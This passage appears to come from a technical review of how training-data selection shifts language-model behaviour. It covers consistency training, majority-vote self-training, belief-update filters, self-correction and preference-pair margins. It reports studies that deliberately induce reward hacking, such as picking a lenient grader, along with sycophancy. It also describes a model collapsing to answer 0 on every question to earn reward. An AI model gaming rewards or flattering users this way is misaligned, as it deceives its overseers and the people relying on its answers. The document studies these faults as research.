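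They produced reward hacking by training models on examples of gaming low-stakes tasks, then tested the models on 24 tasks that offered similar opportunities, such as choosing a lenient grader. For sycophancy, they used about 20 arithmetic conversations in which the user proposes a correct answer and the assistant confirms it. Models trained on these also confirmed wrong answers. For spurious correlations, they used restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance came with a positive rating, then tested the models on reviews that broke this pattern. The fourth fault, emergent misalignment, is broad misbehavior that develops after narrow training. They trained models on 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice and tested them with 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

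Before consistency training, the average rates were 78% for sycophancy, 76% for reward hacking, 40% for spurious correlations and 18% for emergent misalignment.

| Method | How it produces a training target | Chooses among responses to a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | Samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token | Yes |
| Diverse-Decoding | Generates three responses by three different decoding procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers | Yes |
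| Multi-View Consistency | Answers directly, with step-by-step reasoning and in a structured format; keeps the direct answer if at least one of the others agrees | No, but it drops prompts |
| Self-Refinement | Writes a draft, then an improved version | No |
| Self-Rewarding | Writes one response, grades it from 0 to 5 and puts the grade in front of it | No |
| Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) | Uses the model's output on a clean prompt as the target for a version with a misleading cue | No |
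| Activation Consistency Training (ACT) | Does the same with the model's internal activity instead of its output | No |

Only Self-Confidence and Diverse-Decoding are forms of best-of-k sampling. Self-Rewarding trains on every response, including those with low grades, so it is not a filter.

### Less hacking, more sycophancy

Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25%. It reduced spurious correlations in 50%, which is what chance would produce. These percentages come from the paper's table of totals for each fault, where the runs add up to 682 instead of 602. The table includes 160 runs of ACT and BCT, while the text counts 80.

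Africa and Mani rely mainly on these counts because the size of the change varied so much between runs. A run with no change counts as a failure to reduce the fault, so sycophancy did not necessarily rise in the other 75%. The runs started from only 108 faulty models, most of which went through several methods. The paper's significance tests treat the runs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

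The next table gives the average changes in percentage points for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The figures for the first five methods come from the appendix table of means by fault and method. The paper's main text gives smaller reductions in reward hacking for Diverse-Decoding (21.5 points) and Self-Refinement (9.9), apparently because those averages include the 70-billion-parameter models. The last two rows show control experiments.

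| Training targets from | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
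| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| One greedy response, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Best response by reward-model score | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |

ACT and BCT had the largest effects, but they may also have damaged the models. On a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the models averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. These averages are uncertain because they do not match the paper's results for individual models. If they are roughly right, some of the models may have stopped hacking because they had lost much of their general ability.

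### The evidence against selection as the main cause

Best-of-k sampling can change how often the training targets are misaligned only if a response's score is related to whether it is misaligned. Africa and Mani sorted responses by score into ten equal groups and found that the rate of misalignment usually varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. For reward hacking under Diverse-Decoding, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%.

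A range that narrow cannot explain a 27.7-point fall in reward hacking, but it could explain smaller effects. If misalignment rose steadily with score from 47% to 56%, the highest-scoring of three responses would be misaligned 53.75% of the time, 2.25 points more often than a random one. That difference is about half the 4.2-point rise in sycophancy under Self-Confidence.

The clearest exception was reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose top-scoring responses hacked less often than its low-scoring ones. The paper treats this as a case where selection would increase hacking, but its own proposition implies that selection should reduce it. Hacking did fall in this model by an average of 14.9 points across the five methods that generate training text.

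Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates, k, from 1 to 16 when testing reward hacking in the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model. With k = 1 there is nothing to select, yet hacking fell by 17.1% with Self-Confidence, 14.6% with Diverse-Decoding and 22.0% with a version of Self-Rewarding. With k = 16, the reductions were only 9.8%, 9.8% and 7.3%, respectively. Diverse-Decoding increased hacking at k = 2 and k = 4.

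These percentages appear to be changes relative to the starting rate. The paper gives that rate as 22.78% in this test, although its worked example gives about 76% for the same model and fault. A rate of 22.78% matches 41 hacks in 180 responses, and nearly all of the reported changes are whole multiples of 1/41. If the starting count was 41, a 22.0% reduction means nine fewer hacks, and the results for one candidate and sixteen differ by only two to six responses. The test could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect of selection. It also did not cover sycophancy.

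The source of the training targets seemed to matter more. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the targets with answers from an 8-billion-parameter model without the fault, the reduction in hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When the replacements came from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures are both for the same condition, with no targets replaced, so the difference between them gives an idea of the noise.

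They conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the distribution of responses before any selection. Self-Confidence, for example, samples at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts the distribution even when only one response is sampled.

### The greedy control

The strongest evidence for a selection effect comes from a control experiment on four of the models. Africa and Mani had each faulty model answer every prompt once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and then trained it on those answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, more than under three of the methods above, while sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Since Self-Confidence raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, they argue that scoring and selection increase it.

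Other results weaken that contrast. Self-Refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 points and Self-Rewarding by 6.0, though neither method selects among candidates. Diverse-Decoding, which does, reduced sycophancy by 6 to 11 points in three of the five smaller models. Across the methods, the increase therefore does not track whether a method selects among candidates. Africa and Mani suspect that the rewriting step caused Self-Refinement's increase, because that method also starts from a greedy answer.

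By the paper's preferred measure, the greedy control also looks similar to the other methods. It reduced sycophancy in 30% of runs, compared with 24% for both Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, and 12% for Self-Confidence. When Africa and Mani compared Self-Confidence with the greedy control on the same models and random seeds, the difference was 6.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.062). They acknowledge that the two also differ in sampling temperature. Training on one of the three Self-Confidence candidates chosen at random would separate the effect of selection from that of temperature, but they report no such run for sycophancy.

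The largest difference from the greedy control favored Diverse-Decoding, which reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more on matched runs. One of its three candidates is itself a greedy response, so the improvement must come from prompts where the ranking model ranked one of the other two highest. Those two come from different decoding procedures, and choosing among the three at random might have helped just as much.

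In another experiment, closer to ordinary rejection sampling, the faulty model wrote several responses to each prompt and a separately trained reward model picked the best one. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, and the average rose by 1.5 points. Africa and Mani report this as highly significant (p = 0.0004), but their test compares the result with an even chance that the fault falls. With the greedy control, sycophancy fell in 6 of 20 runs, and the difference could easily arise by chance. The experiment does show that sycophancy can persist or grow when an outside model scores the responses.

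### From induced faults to ordinary models

A model that has just learned a fault from a small, artificial data set may respond differently from one that learned a milder version during normal training. The results for instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to act as assistants, make this a serious concern. On average, the five text-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version.

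The five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 4.1 points across five models, but that one base model's 19.8-point increase accounts for 4.0 of those points. The other four models averaged an increase of about 0.2 points. For reward hacking, by contrast, instruction tuning made little difference, with reductions of 16.0 and 14.9 points.

The results also depended on model size. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, none of ten runs reduced reward hacking, which rose by 23.0 points on average. All ten reduced emergent misalignment, by an average of 22.2 points, and nine reduced spurious correlations. Sycophancy rose by 8.2 points. Each set of ten runs came from only two faulty models, so Africa and Mani call these results exploratory.

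Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behavior that is stable across attempts and weakens behavior that is not. The sycophantic responses all followed a template of validation and praise, while the hacks varied widely. Responses from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models also differed about ten times as much on the hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. Larger models may hack more consistently, which would explain the reversal at 70 billion parameters. But they offered that explanation after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

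Irpan and colleagues reported in 2025 that two consistency training methods, ACT and BCT, reduce sycophancy. The same two methods raised it most here, probably because the starting models were different. Both methods train a model to copy its own behavior on clean prompts, which is usually accurate in an ordinary model. The faulty models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so training spread the fault.

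The same dependence on the starting point appears in ordinary instruction-tuned models. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training toward a model's own majority answers reinforced whichever behavior was already dominant, whether safe or harmful. The dependence seen in models with induced faults is therefore likely to carry over to ordinary models. The direction and size of specific effects are much less certain to carry over, since they differed between models. The reductions in particular may not, because further training on almost any data might weaken a recently learned fault.

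### Choosing among ready-made examples

One experiment on an ordinary model isolates the effect of selection. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on subsets of about 300,000 existing examples. Online selection scores examples during training and keeps the best ones. The runs differed only in the selection rule, which in one case was random choice. All subsets contained the same number of tokens, so a rule that favored long answers did not result in more training data.

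High-loss selection kept examples to which the current model gave a low probability. Quality selection used scores for traits such as clarity and completeness, and diversity selection spread the examples across topics. The last rule, balanced selection, started from quality or loss scores but penalized any subset whose mix of response traits differed from that of the full pool. These are the results when each rule kept 10% of the data:

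| Selection rule | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average answer in tokens | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |
| Balanced | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

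High-loss and quality selection produced similar task scores, but their refusal rates for harmful requests differed by more than 8 points. Both increased sycophancy, as did Self-Confidence, even though high-loss selection favors responses to which the model assigns low probability and Self-Confidence does the opposite. The direction of the change in sycophancy therefore depends not only on the model's confidence in the selected responses but also on what else those responses have in common.

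Zeng and colleagues compared the selected examples with the full pool. Long answers were 1.68 times as common after quality selection and 1.42 times as common after high-loss selection. Answers that agreed with the user's premise were 1.22 times as common after quality selection and 1.31 times as common after high-loss selection, which fits the larger rise in sycophancy under high-loss selection. Refusal language was also more common after both kinds of selection, but after high-loss selection the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. A trait's frequency in the selected data therefore did not reliably predict how the model's behavior would change.

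Balanced selection kept nearly all of the gain in task score and removed most of the side effects. Balancing topics alone only reduced the increase in answer length from 12.3% to 10.8%. Adding a balance of response styles reduced it to 4.4%, and balancing everything at once reduced it to 3.1%.

Zeng and colleagues also combine eight measures of behavior into a single drift score, defined in units of the variation between random seeds. By that definition, the score of 0.42 for high-loss selection would be smaller than the variation between seeds, which contradicts their claim that the drift is substantial. The separate measures are a better guide, although the paper gives no error margins for most of them. The drift score can still rank the conditions. For high-loss selection, it fell from 0.57 when the filter kept 1% of the data to 0.29 when it kept 25%, as expected if stricter filters distort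 the data more.

This experiment selected examples from a pool of existing data, so the selection rules changed the mix of prompts as well as the responses. A developer who filters several answers to the same prompt might see smaller effects, because the mix of prompts could stay the same.

### Training toward majority votes

Self-agreement can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual method. The model answers a problem several times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Each attempt that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

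More attempts make the vote more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error for questions with two possible answers. A small sample of attempts may happen to favor the answer that the model gives less often. Alternatively, the answer that the model gives more often may be wrong. If ρ is the probability that one attempt is correct and m is the number of attempts, the chance of the sampling error is at most

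exp(−2m · (ρ − ½)²)

This error shrinks quickly as m grows, but the other kind does not. If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, so voting produces a wrong label more often than a single attempt would. Such cases are common on hard problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

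Training then makes the majority answer more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that fully optimizing this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training takes only part of this step each time, but in the same direction.

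To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

On larger sets of problems, He and colleagues found that majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They tested four other rewards, all based on confidence, and nearly all settings eventually failed. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition. Even the most stable settings for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000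 training steps, or roughly four passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in all three models it tested.

In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science problems learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. Its reasoning about a sugar solution reached the correct mass of 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0. Because all its attempts gave the same answer, they all earned the full reward.

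### Accuracy, calibration and shared errors

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with training on true answers. Two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same mathematics problems in the same order, one with majority votes as labels and the other with correct answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single attempt on new problems had risen by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with correct answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority votes, against 84.5% with correct answers, which suggests that majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more often.

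Training on majority votes also made agreement a worse guide to accuracy. Before training, the share of attempts that matched the majority was 9 points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points after training on majority votes but stayed at 9 to 10 points after training on correct answers. The gap is a rough measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

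*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning with verified answers, like training on self-agreement, can make a model overconfident, because the objective does not reward keeping any probability on alternative answers. Wilson and colleagues ran only a short comparison, so training on correct answers might have widened the gap in a longer run.

Their explanation for the early success of majority voting is also relevant to filters in general. A training step combines the effects of many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because their effects largely cancel out. In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update raised the probability of a correct answer on 82% of them.

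Errors that follow a common rule add up instead. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the expected training update matched the one from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the match at about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the match fell to 0.29. When they flipped about 31% by the same rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one (−0.13).

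Majority-vote labels behaved like random errors, with a match of 0.997. The match was 0.90 for a reward for the model's confidence, or 0.97 after a correction for length, and 0.98 for an outside reward model. Confidence and reward-model scores favor the same kinds of response on every problem, so their errors accumulate. The shortfall was small in this model, but in two instruction-tuned Llama models the match for the length-corrected confidence reward was only 0.76 to 0.79.

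## Experiments that select by the size of a change

Developers also select examples by comparing two measurements and keeping the cases where the two differ most. The difference may be a shift in a model's stated belief after it reads evidence, or an answer that goes from wrong to right on a second try. It may also be a wide gap between the scores of two responses to one prompt, or a large shift in a model's predictions after further training. These filters have different side effects because a large change has different causes in each.

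### Large changes of belief

Suppose a calibrated model gives a claim a probability of 80%, so 80% of such claims are true. It then reads new evidence. Six times in seven, the evidence is mildly favorable and the model's belief rises to 90%. Once in seven, the evidence is strongly unfavorable and the belief falls to 20%. The average change is zero, because six rises of 10 points balance one fall of 60.

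A developer who wants to teach a model to change its mind might keep only conversations in which the belief moves by at least 30 points. Of 700 conversations, this filter removes all 600 in which the belief rises and keeps the 100 in which it drops by 60 points. Each drop is justified, because the unfavorable evidence is 16 times as likely if the claim is false, which moves the odds from 4:1 in favor to 4:1 against. But none of the remaining conversations contain evidence that confirms a belief. A model trained on them could learn that new evidence always calls for a large drop, and would then overreact to weak evidence.

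A model would avoid this if it learned exactly how strong each piece of evidence was, because the evidence is in the prompt. But real models apply what they learn from strong evidence to weak evidence, which is missing from the filtered data. Their responses to the same evidence also vary. Suppose some mild counterevidence should lower a belief from 80% to 70%, and the model lowers it to 75% four times in five and to 50% once in five. The model is right on average, but the filter keeps only the responses that fall to 50%.

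When the model starts out confident, the filter also removes every change that strengthens its initial view. A belief above 70% cannot rise by 30 points, so it can pass only by falling, and for the same reason a belief below 30% can pass only by rising.

### The martingale property

The zero average in this example is a general feature of rational belief. If a reasoner expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. For a reasoner whose current belief is p,

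E[new belief − old belief | old belief = p] = 0

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its changes can be large, and their size can be predictable, as long as the expected change at each step is zero.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that needs no correct answers. They fit a straight line to many belief changes:

change = M × old belief + constant + error

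The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further relative to low ones, which the researchers call entrenchment. A negative score indicates overreaction. Rational updating implies a score of zero, but a model that raised every belief by five points would also score zero, so a zero score does not prove rationality.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. A judge estimated each model's belief at each step of its reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had positive scores. The three exceptions all came from paper review, under a prompt meant to make the model stick to its initial view.

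Scores averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper review and 0.103 on contested opinions. A score of 0.103 means that if one belief starts 50 points above another, its next change tends to be about 5 points higher. Asking the models to think critically barely helped, with an average score of 0.072 compared to 0.075 without that prompt. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

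On forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. He and colleagues describe this relationship as causal, but they found it by comparing different setups, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate it for paper review.

In response to these results, a developer might try to counter entrenchment by training on large changes of belief. The earlier example shows the effect of this selection if we add a second reasoner that starts at 20%, falls to 10% six times in seven and rises to 80% once in seven. Across all conversations, the Martingale Score is zero. Among those with changes of at least 30 points, every belief that starts at 80% falls to 20% and every belief that starts at 20% rises to 80%, so the score is −2. That is about twenty times as large as the entrenchment found on contested opinions, and in the opposite direction.

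### Noise in measured beliefs

The test has a flaw that also affects filters. Suppose a model's belief stays at 80%, but the judge reads it as 90% the first time and 80% the second. The belief seems to start high and then fall. If the first reading is too low, the belief seems to rise, so random errors can make a model with a steady belief seem to overreact.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If true beliefs have variance V and the readings have independent errors with variance σ², a perfectly rational reasoner's expected score is

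−σ² / (V + σ²)

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and readings have an error of 10 points, the score is −0.2. In a simulation with less noise, a rational agent scored −0.035. The correction is to predict the change from the belief measured one step earlier, because the error in that reading is unrelated to the errors in the two readings being compared. With this correction, the simulated agent scored 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction would fail if a judge misread the same phrase at every step, because the errors would no longer be independent.

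They used a second test, which compares the movement in beliefs with the fall in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p), and a rational reasoner's average squared change in belief equals its average fall in uncertainty. In the original example, the average squared change is (6 × 0.1² + 0.6²) / 7 = 0.06, and average uncertainty also falls by 0.06, from 0.16 to 0.10. Among the filtered conversations, the average squared change is 0.36, but uncertainty doesn't fall, because a belief of 20% is as uncertain as one of 80%. Noise also biases this test toward finding overreaction, because it adds movement without adding certainty.

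Akke and colleagues applied both corrected tests to five leading models choosing chemistry and protein experiments. All five overreacted to new results, and their first updates were about three times as large as later ones. This kind of noise pushes scores down, so it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. The difference is more likely because the models in the earlier study reasoned without new data, while these received experimental results at every step. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model needs to be taught to change its mind more.

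A filter for large changes also selects measurement errors, an instance of regression to the mean. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations contain a real change of 50 points and the rest contain none. Each belief is measured once before and once after the conversation, with a standard error of 10 points per measurement. A 30-point filter keeps about 184 of the real changes, but also about 332 conversations in which nothing changed, so almost two thirds of the kept data are errors. Averaging four independent measurements of each belief would remove nearly all of these errors.

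The effect on training depends on where the noise arises. If the judge misread a conversation in which the belief was steady, the model learns little from it about changing beliefs, and the conversation mostly just takes up space in the training set. But if the model wrote that it was 80% sure and later, for no reason, that it was 50% sure, the change is in the text and the model learns to imitate it. Having a judge read the conversation more times would not remove that change.

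Neither team trained a model on belief changes selected for their size, so their experiments do not directly test the prediction, based on the arithmetic above, that such training would teach overreaction. A suitable experiment would train one model on large changes and another on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, then measure how each responds to weak evidence. A developer could avoid much of the problem by selecting conversations by the strength of their evidence, before the model responds, and including some with weak evidence.

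### Corrections that succeed on a second try

An older experiment did train on selected changes, but in answers rather than stated beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to try again, without saying whether the first answer was right.

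They sampled many such conversations and kept only those in which a wrong answer became right. They fine-tuned the model on these and repeated the process for three rounds. In another version, they built artificial corrections by pairing wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs of correct answers to each data set, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table gives the results on 500 test problems, each as a share of all problems.

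| Training data or method | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections plus correct pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Artificial corrections plus correct pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
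| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, the model's second attempts changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the reverse. The filter kept only changes from wrong to right. Just 47% of the model's first answers were wrong, but every conversation left in the data began with a wrong one, so the model could not learn from the data when to keep its answer.

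The results fit this account. After training on successful corrections, the model changed 35% of its correct first answers to wrong ones, up from 30%, and corrected 12% of its wrong first answers, up from 10%. Both kinds of change became somewhat more common, much as the belief example predicts. But the first increase amounts to only 19 of the 500 problems, which could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that the training did not reduce changes from correct to wrong. They did not train on an unfiltered sample of the same conversations, which would have shown how much the filter contributed.

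Adding correct pairs almost eliminated the spoiled answers, but the model then corrected fewer mistakes than it had before any training. A comparison of first and second answers showed that the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all. In the published version, this comparison uses the model trained with the added correct pairs, although the finding is sometimes attributed to filtering for successful corrections. Training on the filtered corrections alone made the model change too many right answers, whereas training on the mixture made it change too little overall.

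A mismatch between the training data and the trained model also contributed. Training on artificial corrections made the model better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. It got worse because its first answers had changed since the data were collected, so selection by outcome does not explain the decline.

The more successful reinforcement learning method also rewards change, but it penalizes bad changes as well. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns a bonus of

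α × (r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant. Turning a right answer wrong costs as much as the opposite change earns, so a model that switches answers at random gains nothing on average if its two answers are equally accurate. Removing the bonus reduced the improvement between tries from 4.4 to 2.6 points. The method also needed an earlier stage that improved second answers while holding first answers close to their original distribution. Without that stage, the improvement was 2.2 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both tries tended to produce a model that gave its best answer first and then left it alone.

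Any reward for improvement can favor a worse first answer. If α is greater than 1 and the rewards for both answers are added to the bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α points, more than the 2 points for two right answers. First-answer accuracy still rose to 60.0%, so the model did not appear to exploit this. A filter that keeps only successful corrections has a similar weakness, since a model that gets everything right the first time produces no examples that pass.

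### Wide gaps between two responses

Developers often build preference pairs with a large reward gap on purpose. *Finding the Sweet Spot*, by Xiao, Ye and colleagues, describes the conventional method as sampling several responses to a prompt and pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest. The gap grows with the number of samples even if the responses get no better. For normally distributed scores, the highest and lowest differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average with five responses and 3.5 with sixteen.

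One reason to prefer wide gaps is that errors in a reward model can reverse the order of two responses. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on selecting preference data, makes this point, and therefore favors pairs with wide gaps and combines several estimates of each gap to reduce the noise. Suppose true gaps and measurement errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The worse response then ranks higher in 36% of pairs with a measured gap of 0.5, but in less than 2% of pairs with a measured gap of 3.

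Regression to the mean still exaggerates the selected gaps. But direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the label for which response is better, so an exaggerated gap does no harm if the order is right.

Selecting pairs with a wide score gap also selects for larger differences in other features that affect the score. Suppose real quality accounts for 80% of the variation in score gaps and length for 20%. Length then contributes an average of 0.6 points to a gap of 3. If its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 across all pairs, the preferred response in pairs with a gap of 3 will usually be longer.

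Researchers disagree about whether wide gaps or narrow ones make better training data. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different gaps. An explicit gap is the difference between two scores from a separate reward model. An implicit gap comes from a language model trained with DPO:

implicit gap = β × log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β × log[π(l) / π₀(l)]

Here w is the preferred response, l the rejected one, π the trained model, π₀ the starting model and β a constant. The gap is positive if training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

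Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used the implicit gap to identify difficult pairs. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and calculated its loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this three times with different splits. The loss on a pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(−implicit gap))

The loss is 0.13 for a pair with a gap of 2, 0.69 for a pair with no gap, and 1.31 for a pair that the model ranks the wrong way by 1 point. Dropping high-loss pairs therefore keeps those that a model trained on other data ranks correctly with a wide gap.

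Training on the easier half raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's from 12.5% to 28.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Some of the gain came from length, because the selected data favored longer responses, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. Adjusting for length reduced the improvement from 16.4 to 12.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 9.8 to 6.7 points for the other.

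They attribute the harm from difficult pairs to limits on the model's capacity. Across three model sizes, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) to 81% for the largest (14 billion). Mislabeled pairs are another possible explanation. To test it, the researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not prevent the decline in performance. This shows that most of those labels were not backwards, but it does not rule out that about half were, since reversing all of them would then have spoiled about as many labels as it corrected. Correcting labels individually with a reward model is a better test, and it raised the two win rates by only 0.6 and 0.4 points.

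The opposite view is that a model gains little from pairs it already ranks correctly. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favors pairs with small implicit gaps and keeps 10% of the data. The DPO loss gives some support for this, because a pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 / (1 + exp(implicit gap)), which is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. But the most influence goes to pairs that the model ranks the wrong way, including those with incorrect labels.

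Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that explicit and implicit gaps often give contradictory ratings of the same data. They propose selecting pairs by how far the model's current implicit gap falls short of the explicit one. By that measure, the model has nothing left to learn from a pair with an explicit gap of 3 and an implicit gap of 3, but a lot to learn from one with gaps of 3 and 0. It has little to learn from a pair with gaps of 0.2 and 0, because the reward model scores the two responses almost equally. Their measure outperformed the existing ones across several models and training objectives. It makes the two positions partly compatible, since in the most useful pairs the reward model clearly favors one response and the model being trained does not yet favor it.

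In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of difficulty by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. They defined easy pairs as those with wide reward gaps and compared them with hard pairs in three kinds of training. Easy pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full data set. The advantage remained when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates, so protection against wrong labels cannot be the only reason for it.

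Difficulty can also refer to the prompt instead of the pair. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* ranks problems by how often the starting model solves them in repeated attempts. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at one problem, training on the hardest problems produced the largest gains, up to 47%, and the easiest produced the smallest. Wibisono and colleagues also tested GRPO and preferred easy examples. The two findings need not conflict, because a problem that a model solves once in eight attempts is hard but still has the largest gap in reward between right and wrong answers that a pass-or-fail reward allows.

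GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If training raises the success rate on an easy problem from 80% to 95%, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers falls from 83% to 34%. If the success rate on a hard problem rises from 10% to 40%, that chance rises from 57% to 98%. Hard problems therefore remain useful for longer, which fits the paper's explanation that they offer more opportunities to learn.

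### Changes caused by target data

Selecting the examples with the largest changes can work well when the developer controls what causes the changes. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, start with a small sample of the kind of data they want a model to do well on. They train the model briefly on this sample and measure how much this changes its predictions on each example in a much larger pool. They then train the final model on the examples with the largest changes.

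The method relies on a symmetry. Let x be an example from the pool, z a target example, and g(x) and g(z) the gradients of their losses, which point in the direction that increases each loss fastest. One small training step of size η on x lowers the loss on z by about

η × g(x) · g(z)

The dot product is the same in either order, so a step on z lowers the loss on x by the same amount. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, −1), their dot product is 5, and a step of size 0.01 on either example lowers the loss on the other by about 0.05. The developer can therefore find out which of thousands of examples would help with the target by training once on the target and seeing which examples' losses fall. The approximation holds only for small steps.

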